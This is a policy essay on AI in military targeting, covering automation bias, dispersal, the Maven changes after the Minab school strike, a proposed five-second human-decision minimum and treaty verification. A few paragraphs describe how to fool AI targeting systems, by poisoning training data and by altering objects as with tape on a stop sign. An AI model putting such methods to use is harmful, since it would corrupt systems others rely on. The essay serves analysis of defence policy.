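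Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, argues that time pressure worsens automation bias and that human-on-the-loop supervision tends to become rubber-stamping in real operations. Drawing on research on air defence by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, it says operators' approval is meaningful only if they understand how the system works and what is happening around the target, and can question the machine's output. By that standard, even a well-trained officer has no real control if the screen shows only a red box and an "approve" button.

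An army can measure whether officers' approval of machine recommendations has become a formality. Suppose a sample shows that the machine is wrong about 10 percent of the time, and officers reject 2 percent of its recommendations. Even if every rejection is correct, they are catching only a fifth of the errors. Planting errors is a more direct test. Airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of harmless luggage to see whether screeners notice. A targeting staff could add a school or an embassy to a practice target list, then check how many officers find it and how long they take.

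Other remedies take more time, and so give up some of the speed for which the army bought the machine. Officers could record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, or a commander could limit how many targets each officer reviews in an hour. The delay may be small, though. In a passage that Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes, Paul Scharre argued that for many weapons a person could approve the target "without sacrificing much in the way of a time delay", because the weapon would still steer itself.

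### Making the rival's speed worth less

A military can also keep making decisions as it does now and reduce what a rival gains from speed. If the rival's quick strike cannot destroy much, or hits the wrong targets, speed no longer makes up for poor decisions and the third premise fails. In the payoff example, this moves the slower state from 0 towards 2, and at 2 it has no reason to follow its rival.

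Dispersal is the simplest method. Suppose an air force has 40 aircraft, an attacker has 40 missiles, and it takes eight missiles to put an airfield and everything on it out of action. If the aircraft share two bases, the attacker needs 16 missiles to destroy them all. If they are spread evenly over ten airfields, all 40 missiles can destroy only five airfields and 20 aircraft. The other 20 aircraft survive however quickly the attacker chose its targets. The US Air Force practises this under the name Agile Combat Employment.

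The drawback is that ten airfields need ten sets of fuel, mechanics and air defences, and an enemy can cut them off from headquarters by jamming the radios. Local commanders then have to decide for themselves. Armies have long trained junior officers to do this, so dispersal does not require handing decisions to software. But the officers at a cut-off airfield will know less about the wider war than a general would.

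Command can also survive an attack if it has spare headquarters, named deputies and several means of communication. Iran kept fighting after the opening strikes of 2026 killed its supreme leader. Nuclear powers usually protect their ability to retaliate by putting weapons on submarines that the enemy cannot find. A government that knows its submarines will survive can spend an hour checking whether an alarm is real, because it will still be able to retaliate afterwards.

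None of this helps with things that cannot move or hide, such as power stations, ports and cities. If the enemy's missiles are fast enough, only fast defences can protect these targets.

Militaries can use deception to exploit a rival's haste. A machine that fires as soon as something looks like a target needs less evidence than a person who waits for a second look, so a cruder fake will fool it. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre describes a test in which engineers spent six days training an AI system to detect US Marines as they walked around. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed up as a fir tree. A human sentry would have noticed the box, but the system had learned to recognise people walking.

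That system was built some years ago, and newer ones were trained on far more images. But an enemy with a good intelligence service will look for whatever they still get wrong. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes two ways to cause such errors. An enemy can corrupt a system's training data so that the system always mistakes one kind of object for another. Or it can alter the object itself, as researchers did when they stuck tape on a stop sign and made software read it as a speed limit sign.

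People fall for tricks as well. In 2022 Ukraine used wooden copies of American rocket launchers, which Russian drones spotted. The Washington Post reported that the copies drew at least ten cruise missiles in a few weeks. Slower human judgement therefore helps against deception only when people use the extra time to check something the machine ignores, such as whether the launcher ever moves.

A trick may not last, since the enemy can retrain its machines once it understands what went wrong. Deception can also do harm. If a fake looks like the start of an attack, a machine that acts too quickly may respond with a real attack. An army that disguised its trucks as ambulances would break the laws of war and teach enemy machines to shoot at ambulances.

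### What Central Command changed after Minab

Some militaries have tried to improve their own decisions without giving up speed. After the strike on the school in Minab, US Central Command, Palantir and the office that runs Maven made dozens of changes to the system. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, says Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also get more information from public sources, which might include a school's website. Staff must follow stricter procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

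Central Command thus dealt with a mistake in fast targeting partly by adding more AI. This could work well. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains one school, and the software flags a school 90 percent of the time and a genuine target 5 percent of the time. It will flag about 51 targets. At 20 minutes each, checking those would take 17 hours of analysts' time, or about a day for two analysts, compared with 333 hours for the whole list.

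If the software also flagged 30 percent of genuine targets, it would produce about 300 flags and 100 hours of work. Staff with a deadline would soon learn to dismiss them. In February, according to CNN, senior officials had already ignored warnings to recheck old intelligence. A better warning does little good if a busy official can click it away, and it is unclear from the published accounts of the changes whether a flag stops a strike until somebody has resolved it.

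Maven cannot correct outdated entries in the military's main intelligence databases. If a school remains listed as a naval building, each new target list may include it again, and the software has to catch the error every time. If it has a 90 percent chance of catching the error on each list, and the checks are independent, there is a 41 percent chance that it misses the error at least once in five lists. Correcting the database entry once would remove this risk permanently. The Yeshiva World reports that some defence officials and outside experts still worry that old or incorrect intelligence could lead to deadly mistakes.

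### A five-second minimum

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule if a mission made it necessary, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt. The rule is meant to make human approval the default, so that anyone who wants to remove it has to justify doing so.

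The group bases the figure on research into how quickly people grasp a situation. It reports that people understand very little in less than about three seconds, and that extra time helps most up to about seven. Some of the evidence comes from driving studies. In one, Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter (2017) showed people short clips of traffic and asked them to reconstruct the scene. Their errors in placing the cars stopped falling at around 7 to 12 seconds, but their estimates of the cars' relative speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. An officer who has to decide whether a man is carrying a missile or a pipe on his shoulder probably needs at least as long as a driver. The group itself puts five seconds at the lower end of the range in which judgement is possible.

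The proposed five-second minimum would add very little time to most attacks. In a kill chain that lasts an hour, five seconds is about 0.14 percent of the total. But such a short minimum would not stop anyone from approving targets carelessly. One officer could give each target the full five seconds and still approve 1,000 in 83 minutes. The Israeli officer who said he added nothing as a human spent about 20 seconds on each name, four times the minimum.

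The proposal's examples don't support it well. Americans for Responsible Innovation relies heavily on the Patriot losses of 2003, and says that the operator who shot down the British Tornado had less than ten seconds. The British board of inquiry put the time at about a minute. On either figure, the crew may well have had more than five seconds, and the rule would in any case exempt Patriot as a time-critical defence. The American F/A-18 was lost because nobody realised that an order would make the system fire. A pause before firing might have helped there, if the crew had known that the pause had begun.

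The group replies that time is only the first condition. No training or better display can help an operator who has half a second, so a law should guarantee the time and other measures should make it useful. For example, the group proposes a certificate, issued before the Pentagon buys a system, that lists the system's training data, known faults and unsuitable uses. Maven shows why this might matter. Its image recognition was trained mainly on data from Afghanistan and worked badly when the United States applied it to Ukraine in 2022, until developers added satellite pictures of Ukraine. A label reading "not tested outside Afghanistan" would have warned users from the first day.

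### What governments have agreed

If rivals agreed to keep people in charge of combat decisions, and kept to the agreement, the fifth premise would be false and nobody would have to respond. So far they have agreed on little, and only some of that is in writing.

The clearest American and Chinese statement covers only nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use them, and the White House included this in its written account of the meeting. The Senate committee's draft of June 2026 would make a similar rule binding on the United States. It would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets. A separate bill proposed banning that as well.

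Two years after the Biden meeting, Xi discussed AI with President Trump in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The Chinese account used the broader wording that AI should stay "always under human control", according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke.

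Even if it were put in writing, Bessent's version would allow a lot, because an operator who approves an attack every 7.5 seconds is involved in the decision, and so is a commander who switched on an autonomous weapon the day before. The two governments may gain more from a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Washington announced after an earlier summit in September, according to Axios. If automated forces clashed by accident and the fighting lasted for days, one side could use the channel to explain that it did not order the attack, but the channel would be of little use in a clash that lasted three minutes.

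States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. In 2019 they agreed that people must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of force. They later asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a treaty. The UN General Assembly decides by vote, and in December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 to 3, with Russia voting against, but such resolutions are not binding. The countries that want a ban could write a treaty among themselves, but those most likely to build fast autonomous weapons would probably not join.

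### Checking a speed limit

A treaty limiting how fast weapons may make decisions would be unusually hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, and satellites can photograph silos, but whether a weapon needs human approval to act is a software setting that an army could change as soon as inspectors left. Governments would also refuse to show rivals their weapons' code, since a rival might use it to find a way to defeat them.

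A ship's response times can rule out human approval but can't confirm it. If the ship answers every approach within a fifth of a second, no person can be approving its responses. If it always takes six seconds, a person on board may be deciding, or a machine may be waiting six seconds before it responds.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution to this in 2013. A weapon would record each attack, including the information the operator saw and the time of approval. The army would keep the record secret and send an international body only a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the record. If another state later complained about an attack, the army would have to produce the record, which would no longer match the fingerprint if anyone had altered it. The Senate committee's draft would already require the Pentagon to keep records of how weapons select targets, a small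 step in this direction. Such records could show that an operator approved an attack after five seconds, but not that the operator had thought about it. An army that was losing a war might also refuse to produce them.

Rules about visible conduct are easier to check. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed not to simulate attacks by aiming guns and missiles at each other's ships, and met every year to discuss incidents. They needed no inspectors to check compliance, because a captain can see where a nearby gun is pointing.

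Distance can likewise partly replace a speed limit. If two countries keep their armed drones 50 kilometres from a border, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs half an hour to reach it. People on the other side have that time to telephone, however fast the drone's software decides. Both governments can use radar to check that the zone is empty. A missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour would cross the same zone in just over three minutes.
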